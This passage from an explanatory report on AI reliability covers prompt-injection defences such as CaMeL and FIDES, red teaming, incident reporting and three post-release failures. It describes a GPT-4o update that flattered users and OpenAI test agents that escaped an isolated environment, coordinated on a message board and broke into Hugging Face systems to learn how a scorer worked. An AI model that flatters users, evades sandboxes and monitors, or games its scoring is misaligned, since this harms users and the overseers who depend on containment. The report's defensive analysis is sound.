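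Threat modelling would not identify the danger to the man who cancels his visit because of chest pain, since no attacker is involved. Khlaaf therefore recommends threat modelling as one part of a larger safety assessment.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Older software has a weakness that looks similar. Suppose the clinic's website asks for a surname and looks it up in a database. If the program pastes the visitor's text straight into a database command, a visitor can type part of a command instead of a name, and the database will carry it out. Engineers call this SQL injection, after SQL, the language of the commands.

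Programmers fix this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a gap for the surname, and sends the surname separately. The database treats anything in the gap as a name, even if it looks like a command.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. A model receives the supplier's instructions and the patient's email as a single run of text and predicts what comes next. The supplier can put markers around the email, but Rescorla points out that these don't reliably prevent confusion. The model has no equivalent of the gap in the database command. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that the model treats as an instruction. David C thinks engineers may never be able to eliminate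 such attacks as they can SQL injection.

Fritz (2025), in *Fundamental Risks in the Current Deployment of General-Purpose AI Models*, also identifies the lack of separation between data and instructions as the core problem, and adds that it is unclear how to impose that separation on current models.

Filtering is also difficult at the clinic because legitimate emails contain instructions the assistant should follow, such as "Please move my visit to Tuesday." A filter that removed every instruction would remove these requests too. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, criticise earlier benchmarks for leaving out helpful instructions of this kind, because a defence can then score well by ignoring everything that looks like an instruction. At the clinic, a proper request often differs from an attack only in whether the sender is entitled to what she asks for.

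Developers try to make attacks harder by training models to prioritise the supplier's instructions, marking outside text, and screening it with a second model. These measures help, but adaptive attacks, which adjust to the defence they face, have defeated many defences that rely on the model or a filter. A screening model may also make the same errors as the main model. David C tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

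David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into acting for them. A human equivalent is a receptionist who reads out a patient's record to any caller who sounds like a doctor. Engineers can usually fix a conventional program that has this fault, but David C advises them to assume that a language model will sometimes be tricked and to limit the damage. If the remaining risk is too great, a language model may be the wrong tool.

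### Limiting what a misled assistant can do

Least privilege limits damage by giving each component only the permissions its task needs. According to David C, a supplier that connects a model to a tool should consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to that tool. If an assistant can cancel any visit in a calendar, one misleading email could in principle cause it to cancel them all.

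David C also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion. While a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. When the assistant reads a patient's email, the calendar software would let it see and change only her visits. Even if the email completely misled the assistant, the assistant could do little more than she could have done by asking.

This works only if the software can verify who wrote the email, and sender addresses are easy to fake. It could send a confirmation link to the telephone number in the patient's record before making any change. The assistant must then be unable to alter that number.

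Engineers can also make every action pass through a check outside the model. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account (a login for a program). The restrictions belong in permissions and policy gates that the agent can't waive. The clinic's gate might allow one change per email, hold every cancellation for the receptionist, and refuse to send replies to an address that isn't in the patient's record.

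*LivePI* (2026) tested a policy gate on an agent that worked with email accounts, private information, cryptocurrency wallets and firewall settings. The researchers added seven rules specific to this setup to the gate's built-in ones, and none of their attacks succeeded. The gate also rarely interrupted the agent during 123 ordinary tasks, which involved 899 tool calls. However, *LivePI* cautions that the custom rules did not cover many of the tools used in those tasks, so interruptions may have been rare partly because the gate had little to check.

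A gate can refer doubtful actions to a person. However, Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft warn in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) that frequent requests lead to "confirmation fatigue". Attackers can also deceive the person who confirms.

Isolation means keeping parts of a system separate, so that an attacker who controls one can't reach the others. The supplier could open attachments in a separate program that has no passwords, internet connection or calendar access. It could also clear the assistant's memory after each email, so that text from one patient can't influence how it handles the next patient's email. Isolation works only if the barriers hold, and they failed in the cybersecurity tests that agents escaped.

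Permissions and gates usually check one action at a time, which isn't always enough. Suppose the practice manager asks the assistant to summarise the day's complaints and send the summary to the senior doctor. The assistant needs permission to read many patients' emails and to send a message, and a misleading email might get it to send the summary to someone else. The supplier could forbid messages to outsiders, but that would also block harmless ones, such as sending the clinic's opening hours to an outside lawyer. The gate can distinguish an acceptable message from a leak only if it has a record of where the contents came from.

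### Tracking where information came from

Information-flow control gives the gate this information. The software labels every piece of data and works out new labels whenever the system combines data. Costa and colleagues use confidentiality labels, which record who may read the data, and integrity labels, which record whether it comes from a trusted source.

Their rule for combining confidentiality labels is set intersection, so only people who may read every part may read the result:

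| Data | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Patients' complaints | Manager, senior doctor |
| Staff rota | Manager, senior doctor, receptionist |
| A summary that uses both | Manager, senior doctor |

For integrity, a mixture of trusted and untrusted data is untrusted, so combining the manager's trusted request with an email from outside gives an untrusted result. A policy can then forbid the system from sending a message to an outside address if untrusted text may have influenced the decision to send it.

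Applied strictly, this would soon paralyse the assistant. Once the model has read a single email, the software must treat everything the model decides afterwards as untrusted. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES to reduce the problem. It handles the manager's request roughly as follows:

1. FIDES fetches the complaints and stores them in a variable, a named container. The main model sees only the name, such as "complaints", so its instructions stay trusted.
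2. A second, quarantined model reads the complaints and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
3. FIDES puts the summary in another variable with the labels it inherited from the complaints.
4. The main model asks to send that variable to the senior doctor. Ordinary software compares the labels with the policy and allows or refuses the request.

The main model sometimes needs a fact from the hidden text, such as whether any complaint is urgent. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form, for example "yes" or "no". An attacker may still cause a wrong answer but can't insert a paragraph of new instructions into it.

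Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 user tasks and 70 tools in settings such as an office, a bank and a travel agency. Some of the data the agent reads contains attackers' instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Without policy checks, some attacks succeeded against each design they tested, including FIDES, so hiding untrusted data from the model was not enough by itself.

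With policy checks off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. A basic agent reads everything directly, so strict policies block more of its later actions.

### Making the plan before reading the data

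*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), from a group at Google and ETH Zurich, takes the same idea further with a system called CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains the design. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the outside data. It writes a short program for the whole task before the system opens any emails. In the manager's case, the program would fetch the complaints, give them to a quarantined model to summarise, and send the result to the senior doctor.

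A separate interpreter then runs the program. It tracks where each value came from and checks the security policies before every tool call. Instructions in an email can't add a step that sends the summary to a stranger, because the model that wrote the program never sees the email.

The program can contain branches. For example, it might send the summary to the senior doctor if a complaint is urgent and save it for Monday otherwise. An attacker could influence which branch runs by making a trivial complaint look urgent, but couldn't add a third branch.

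CaMeL doesn't ensure that the summary is accurate. Rescorla calls designs of this kind "at best a partial solution", since they can prevent unwanted actions but not a slanted assessment. A patient could still influence how the summary describes her complaint, and the senior doctor might act on that description.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as stopping nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on newer models in a harder setup where a coordinating agent divides each AgentDojo task among several specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks for each model and design, without additional security policies. The table shows how many succeeded.

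| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL inside each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, so its figure may be low because it was too weak to do what the attackers wanted, rather than because it resisted them.

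GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any added defence, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't show strong models can do without CaMeL, because the benchmark's attacks were fixed. They cite a large public competition in which people adapted their attacks and had some success against every leading model. The table therefore can't show how much protection CaMeL adds to GPT-5.5. The reason to use CaMeL with GPT-5.5 is that CaMeL's design doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

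The few attacks that got past CaMeL exploited the connections between agents. Each agent treated messages from the coordinating agent as trusted instructions, but some of those messages contained text from outside. In one demonstration, text from a database passed through two agents as harmless data and reached a third as part of its instructions. The third agent then emailed job applicants' details to an outsider, even though all three agents used CaMeL and worked as designed.

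Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks anything derived from a tool's output from entering the instruction channel. A known flaw in their current software is that it can miss a dependency when untrusted data affects a value only indirectly, by determining which branch of a program runs.

CaMeL has larger drawbacks than the attack results alone show. On a second benchmark, with 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. The extra protection between agents lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest two. Someone also has to document the exact format of every tool's results, because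 the privileged model must write a program to handle those results without seeing them.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

Most of the lost tasks failed because the program fixed its steps too early. An agent might discover halfway through a task that it needs another tool. An ordinary agent can call that tool, but one that uses CaMeL can follow only the paths in its program.

The rigid plans could also cause errors without an attack. In several of the maintenance tasks, one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for something similar. The program had no step to detect the substitution, so it continued with the substituted data. At the clinic, this might mean booking a patient with whichever doctor the calendar returned.

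*AutoDojo* (2026) found that defences become less effective as a request leaves more to outside content. It sorts tasks into three groups, shown here with examples from the clinic:

| Type of task | Example | What the user has settled in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | "Move Mr Lind's visit to 3 p.m. on Tuesday" | The action and all its details |
| Parameters open | "Book the follow-up on the date in the hospital's letter" | The action, but not the date |
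| Action open | "Deal with everything in the inbox" | Neither |

Least privilege is hardest to apply to the last type. Someone has to set the permissions before the work begins, when nobody can know yet which ones the agent will need. Broad permissions give an attacker more to misuse, while narrow ones block legitimate work. The agent could ask the user each time, but this leads to confirmation fatigue.

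Benchmarks have tended to understate this problem. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. An average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo, and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a request to log in before paying.

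They tested ten defences on these tasks and concluded that almost all were either not secure enough or blocked too much legitimate work. CaMeL and other designs that rely on an initial plan completed far fewer tasks. Two filters mistook helpful instructions for attacks so often that the agents using them completed almost nothing. Progent, a system that adjusts an agent's permissions as it works, had trouble choosing the right permissions when the set of tools was larger.

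Their comparison of defences used GPT-4o, now an old model, and Peters-Gill and colleagues measured smaller losses for stronger models. But even a stronger model can't plan for a fact it will learn only by opening an email. The multi-agent tests also reused AgentDojo's tasks, nearly all of which an agent can plan in advance.

These benchmarks can also overstate how much useful work a defence loses under attack, because some of the attacked tasks are impossible to complete. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows an AgentDojo task in which the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the attacker's text has replaced the bill's contents. No agent could complete that task, however well it resisted the attack.

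The operating boundary of the clinic's assistant allows only a few actions, so the supplier can write a branch for each one in advance, even though the assistant's everyday job is also to "deal with everything in the inbox". A quarantined model would sort each email into "book", "move", "cancel" or "refer to the receptionist" and extract a date in a fixed format. Ordinary software would do the rest, with access only to the sender's own visits. A misleading email might still send the software down the wrong branch, but it could affect only one patient's appointments.

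The developer of a general agent can't write such a list of branches, because people may ask the agent to do anything its tools allow. A defined operating boundary makes hazards easier to find and also lets the supplier work out which permissions to withhold.

### What "red teaming" can test

Some of the evidence about these defences comes from red teaming, a term that AI developers borrowed from security. Khlaaf objects that its meaning has changed. In security, a red team stages a realistic attack on an organisation to test whether its staff can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and later updating the model. Khlaaf thinks "boundary testing" or "stress testing" would usually be more accurate, since both mean trying unusual inputs that may expose unknown failures.

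Khlaaf has a similar complaint about severity scores such as DREAD and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank weaknesses by how serious they are and how easily someone could exploit them. She cites research that found such scores subjective and lacking in rigour. The scores also rate individual vulnerabilities, while many hazards come from the design as a whole. A flaw that reveals one patient's appointment might get a low score, even if the patient is hiding from a violent former partner.

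Probing a model finds real faults, whatever people call the practice. A public competition cited by Peters-Gill and colleagues showed weaknesses in models that can look perfect on a fixed benchmark. Fritz wants testing to become more adaptive, because developers can tune a model to pass a fixed set of tests, deliberately or not. He still prefers mathematical guarantees where researchers can obtain them, since later attacks can't overturn them.

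Khlaaf's objection is largely compatible with this reply. She accepts that probing can uncover hazards but denies that it measures how well an organisation would withstand an attack. If testers get the clinic's assistant to reveal a record, the supplier learns that it can leak records, but the supplier learns much less from a week of failed attempts, because a real attacker may have more time or a better idea.

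The supplier could also run a red-team exercise in the original sense. Outsiders would attack a copy of the system without the staff being warned, and the supplier would measure how long the staff took to notice and cut off the assistant's access. David C recommends logging enough to make this possible, perhaps including the model's full inputs and outputs. Attackers usually need several attempts to refine an attack, so a run of refused tool calls may be an early warning.

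### Reporting weaknesses and following standards

People outside the company may find a weakness first. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, they report it privately, give the company time to fix it, and publish the details afterwards. Some companies also pay for useful reports through bug bounties.

Conventional vulnerability disclosure usually ends with a patch. When someone finds a prompt that misleads the clinic's assistant, the model's developer can train against it, but similar prompts may still work. The supplier can often do more by removing a permission or adding a rule to the gate. The finder may not know which company to tell, so the supplier needs a public contact address and an agreed way to pass reports to the developer. A useful report would give the model version, the connected tools and the number of attempts, because the same prompt may fail next time.

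Khlaaf discusses proposals to extend bug bounties from vulnerabilities to harmful behaviour in general. She doubts that security scores can rank such harms properly. For example, someone might report that an assistant gives worse service to patients who write in Polish. This is a serious problem, but it involves no attacker, and a security team may not know what to do with the report. The supplier would have to send it to whoever carries out the safety assessment.

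Standards bodies have begun to cover attacks on AI. The European standards organisation ETSI has published baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems as TS 104 223. David C aligned his advice on prompt injection with these requirements. He recommends making developers and managers aware of the problem, designing the system so that ordinary software limits its actions, making attacks harder, and monitoring for them. He emphasises design most. Fritz notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes prompt injection in its published list of threats.

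NIST's broader AI Risk Management Framework divides an organisation's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. Pan and colleagues also describe a 2026 NIST draft on testing and evaluation, in which an organisation states its objectives, builds evaluations for its own context, applies the measurements and then questions the evidence. A supplier could follow each step and still give its assistant too many permissions. Pan and colleagues stress that frameworks can guide this work but can't replace measured results for the exact system in use.

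### What 53 experts thought money could achieve

Researchers have also asked which kinds of security work deserve more funding. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 specialists to rate up to 105 areas of AI reliability and security research. Of these, 53 did so, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral.

The raters assessed each area's importance by rating the claim that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage). They assessed tractability by rating the claim that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The table gives average ratings, with the number of raters in brackets.

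| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Supply-chain integrity and secure development | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) |
| Confidential computing and isolation | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
| Protecting model weights and managing keys | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) |
| Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) |

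O'Brien and colleagues conclude that applied security engineering, which covers the first four areas, is highly important but not tractable at that price. They suggest larger, multi-year programmes. The respondents were more hopeful about monitoring agents and about security between agents.

The samples are very small. Only four people rated access control, so if one of them had answered 5 instead of 2, its tractability would have risen from 2.75 to 3.5. The ratings for the first four areas are also close to neutral, which suggests that respondents were unsure what $10 million could achieve rather than convinced it would achieve little. People chose which areas to rate based on their expertise, and some may have favoured their own field. They answered between December 2024 and early March 2025, shortly before the CaMeL paper appeared.

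## What can be learned from failures after release?

Once the clinic's assistant is in use, patients will send it emails that its supplier never thought to test, and it will mishandle some of them. Reliability engineers treat each failure as information about the design, which they use through a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS).

### From a report to a repair

Each time someone reports a failure, an engineer looks for the cause, and the team changes the design and checks whether failures of that kind become rarer. If the repairs work, the failure rate falls over time, which engineers call reliability growth.

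In the earlier fault tree, the clinic's assistant wrongly cancelled 16 visits in every 10,000 emails, ten of them because it misread a date. If the supplier repairs the date reading completely, the rate should fall to six. The clinic receives 10,000 emails in 50 working days, so the supplier can check this within a few months. A repair meant to stop strangers who pose as patients is much harder to check, because they succeed only about five times a year. The supplier would need a little over seven months without a case before it could claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen at all.

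Pan and colleagues count any corrective change to an AI system's software or rules as a repair, such as retraining the model, tightening a gate or removing a permission. These repairs have different side effects. A rule that holds every cancellation for the receptionist does not change the model. Retraining may change how the model handles emails unrelated to the fault, so it can cause new failures and make old test results unreliable. A rollback to the previous version brings back that version's faults, but its old test results become valid again if nothing else has changed.

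Some AI systems may eventually change themselves. Pan and colleagues would treat every change that such a system keeps as a repair, giving it a version number, testing it independently and comparing failure rates before and after. A better test score isn't enough, because the system may have learned to exploit the test.

### Staged release and drift

Since a repair can make things worse, developers often release a new version to a small "canary" group of users first. This limits the damage but makes small declines in quality harder to detect. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are normally poor and a new version spoils another 0.8%. In 1,000 requests, the developer would see about 58 poor answers instead of 50, a difference that chance often produces. In 100,000 requests, it would see about 5,800 instead of 5,000, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but by then the new version would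 have spoiled about 800 answers.

Performance can also change without a deliberate release, so engineers monitor for drift. The clinic's supplier could give the assistant the same 200 emails every night and compare the results with known answers. If the assistant starts to fail on these, the model or one of its tools has probably changed. If it still handles them well but the receptionist corrects it more often, patients have probably started to write different emails. Pan and colleagues also suggest tracking how often a system abstains, how often people override it and how often its tools return errors.

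Because some alarms will be false, Pan and colleagues recommend stronger responses for more severe risks, starting with extra logging and moving up to asking a person to confirm the action, blocking it or isolating the system.

### What 479 disengagements show

To find out whether repairs are working, engineers have to compare failures with the amount of use, called exposure. For a car, exposure is usually mileage. A disengagement occurs when a self-driving test car leaves autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements on public roads in California, reported by four companies between December 2017 and November 2019.

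| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in the rate each month | Dispersion (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 1.12 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles. Zoox's cars drove fewer than 100,000.

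For each company, the analysis uses this model:

expected disengagements in month t = miles driven that month × exp(α + βt)

Here α sets the company's starting disengagement rate and β sets its trend. Cruise's β is −0.072, so its rate is multiplied by exp(−0.072), or about 0.93, each month. The expected number of disengagements is proportional to the miles driven, so it doubles in a month with twice as much driving.

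The simplest version of the model uses a Poisson distribution, in which the variance of the monthly counts around the trend equals their mean. The real counts varied more than that, which statisticians call overdispersion. The dispersion φ is the ratio of the observed variance to the Poisson variance, and it was about 2 at Waymo. To correct for overdispersion, Pan and colleagues multiply the standard error of β, which measures the uncertainty of the trend, by the square root of φ.

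For Waymo, β is −0.021 and the uncorrected standard error is 0.011. The 95% interval, about two standard errors either way, runs from −0.043 to almost zero, which looks like weak evidence of improvement. The corrected standard error is 0.016 (0.011 × √2.03), which widens the interval to between −0.052 and +0.010, so Waymo's rate might have been falling by as much as 5% a month or rising by as much as 1%. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is better to keep monitoring than to report progress. The improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain after the correction, while Zoox's cars had driven too little for a firm conclusion.

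Even a clear downward trend wouldn't prove that the cars had become safer. A nervous test driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and a dangerous moment that the driver fails to notice doesn't appear in the data. A company could also lower its rate by moving its tests to easier roads. The correction allows for extra variation between months but doesn't identify its cause.

### What is the mileage of an agent?

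Pan and colleagues think engineers could analyse agents in the same way, measuring exposure in task-hours or tool calls. The choice of unit matters. Suppose the clinic's assistant makes four tool calls per email and 50 mistakes in 50,000 emails, which is one mistake per 4,000 calls. An update then makes it check the calendar more often, raising the total to eight calls per email, and it still makes 50 mistakes in 50,000 emails. Its mistake rate per call has halved, but the patients are no better off. The clinic should count emails, or perhaps cancellations, which carry the most serious hazard.

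Someone also has to record the failures and the exposure. The clinic's supplier can count the emails, and the receptionist sees many of the mistakes. The developer of the underlying model can count requests from all its customers but usually can't tell which answers caused trouble. If people download a model and run it themselves, perhaps nobody has either number.

Pan and colleagues want each failure logged with the exposure (how much the system was used), the system's version, its tools and permissions, the severity and the corrective action. They found no public collection of field records for agents that includes this information. Because written accounts of incidents lack exposure data, the researchers use them only to classify causes, not to calculate failure rates. One can still learn a lot from such accounts, as three examples show.

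### A flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model in training for the kind of answer users gave a thumbs-up. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

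The update did well in automated tests, none of which specifically tracked flattery, and in a trial with a small number of users. But the measures in such trials include thumbs-up ratings. Training on these ratings had probably helped cause the problem, so the trial shared a weakness with the training it was supposed to check. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

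OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. It monitored feedback over the weekend and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Despite the short delay, the release reached very many people, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

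For the longer term, OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when it can't measure them well. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. This change in the operational profile made flattery more harmful, because more users were asking about decisions such as whether to leave a marriage.

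### A month of complaints

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the models' answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Main correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers from one model, Sonnet 4 | New routing rules from 4 September |
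| A wrong setting disturbed the choice of words | 25 August | For example, Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | Rollback on 2 September |
| New code exposed a hidden fault in a compiler, which translates code for the chips | Late August | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Rollbacks on 4 and 12 September |

The first fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load between servers made it worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

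Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did. The company at first couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. The first correction was a rollback that fixed the second fault, 28 days after the first fault began. *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in Anthropic's public incident log, marks the incident as resolved on 17 September.

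An earlier repair had hidden the third fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the software sometimes lost the most probable word, and they added a workaround. The following August, they removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. This exposed users to a deeper fault, in a shortcut for finding the most probable words, that the workaround had also been hiding. Anyone who judged the December repair by the failure rate alone would have considered it a success, even though the deeper fault remained.

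Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on the systems that serve users, but in March and April 2026 three more changes made Claude Code worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* describes the first. On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning to speed up answers, after internal tests had found only slightly worse results on most tasks. It reversed the change on 7 April. Anthropic acknowledged that the complaints were again hard to tell from normal variation at first, and that its evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. The causes were new, so the 2025 repairs had not necessarily failed, but slow detection was still a problem half a year later.

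### Agents outside their test boundary

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity exercises escaped an environment meant to be isolated and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they exchanged messages on an improvised board and looked outside the environment for ways to get a passing score. Pan and colleagues classify such incidents as reliability failures because the system operated outside the limits specified for the test.

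OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer OpenAI technical report show how long the problem had been developing.

| Date in 2026 | What people could have noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn the significance of this |
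| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the test | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity made an internal service fail, which raised another alert | Took the service offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Had not yet detected it |
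| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| 19–20 July | A further alert led to an investigation | Began stopping the tests, then connected its agents to the break-in |

OpenAI's decisive alert came eight days after the break-in began and nearly eight weeks after the first sighting in May. Staff had traced two alerts to the agents' activity, so the reporting part of the loop had worked at least twice. No corrective action followed in June. The July repairs closed the weaknesses that staff had found, but the agents still tended to look for others, and they had set up a new message board by 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

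OpenAI already had monitors that read an agent's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. However, OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at detecting such behaviour, so the version available in July might have done less well.

After the discovery, OpenAI shut down the models involved and rebuilt the affected systems. It now requires reasoning monitors whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. OpenAI is also training models to stop when a task is impossible. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises the agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

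OpenAI gave two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, access to the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, of which roughly 1,200 were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. These figures don't give a reliable failure rate, because one agent started the main board and the others found it, so the 700 failures were not independent. Statistically, the attack is closer to a single event, an extreme case of the bunching in the disengagement data. The tests also ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer.

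The cause isn't entirely settled either. OpenAI mainly explains it as an attempt by the agents to look up solutions. METR found that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers but feared that the scorer would reject them. OpenAI also describes this fear. The right fix depends on the cause, since hiding the solutions better would do little about agents that can already produce them.

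METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text, though METR states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The investigation did not cover the events in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, so METR did not assess whether the repairs would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR calls for investigations that would assess this, while acknowledging that a full one could take weeks or months.

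### Incident databases and aviation

Aviation has had institutions for such investigations for decades. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents independently of the airline, the manufacturer and the aviation regulator. NASA runs a system in which pilots and air traffic controllers can confidentially report near misses in return for some protection from penalties. Authorities know how many hours aircraft fly, so they can calculate accident rates. They can't calculate near-miss rates from the reports, because nobody knows what share of near misses people report.

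AI incident databases resemble the near-miss system more than the accident investigations. They collect accounts from news stories, companies and researchers, and a supplier can search them for failures in systems like its own. Pan and colleagues consider a registry of agent incidents useful for finding cases but not for estimating rates. Database operators usually can't compel a company to explain what happened. One reader, commenting on the online copy of METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's control over access and asked for "NTSB-level access" for severe incidents, required by law if necessary.

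Some reporting is already compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. SB 53, a California law from 2025, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Both laws focus on severe harm, so neither would require reports of the clinic's misplaced appointments, although a supplier could learn a lot from a thousand such errors.

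Incident reporting was one of three measures that stood out when Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists about 27 measures that developers of large models could take. The survey counted reporting near misses and sharing security information as part of incident reporting. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that it would be effective, and 98% thought it technically feasible.

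These figures are expectations rather than results, and the survey asked only about measures that were legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. Only about 8% of the respondents worked in industry, where people would know best how willingly companies report their own failures. The Hugging Face incident also shows that a report may achieve little if the person who receives it decides that nothing needs to stop.

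### Failures nobody noticed

All three cases became known because somebody noticed something odd, such as gushing praise, Thai characters in an English answer or a service that stopped working. A reader has no such clue when a model leaves one important fact out of a summary. Few reported incidents may therefore mean that a product is reliable, or that its users do not recognise its failures.

The clinic can estimate how many mistakes go unreported. Suppose patients complain about 12 wrong bookings in a year. The supplier has someone check a random 10,000 of that year's 50,000 emails and finds ten mistakes. This suggests about 50 mistakes that year, and plausibly between 24 and 92, so patients reported at most about half of them. At a minute per email, the check takes 167 hours.

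The checker should also look for cases like the man with chest pain, where the assistant did exactly what the email asked.

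## Can a safety case be made for a general model?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In many industries, engineers write safety cases to explain how test results, hazard analyses and incident records together support that conclusion, because this evidence doesn't establish it by itself.

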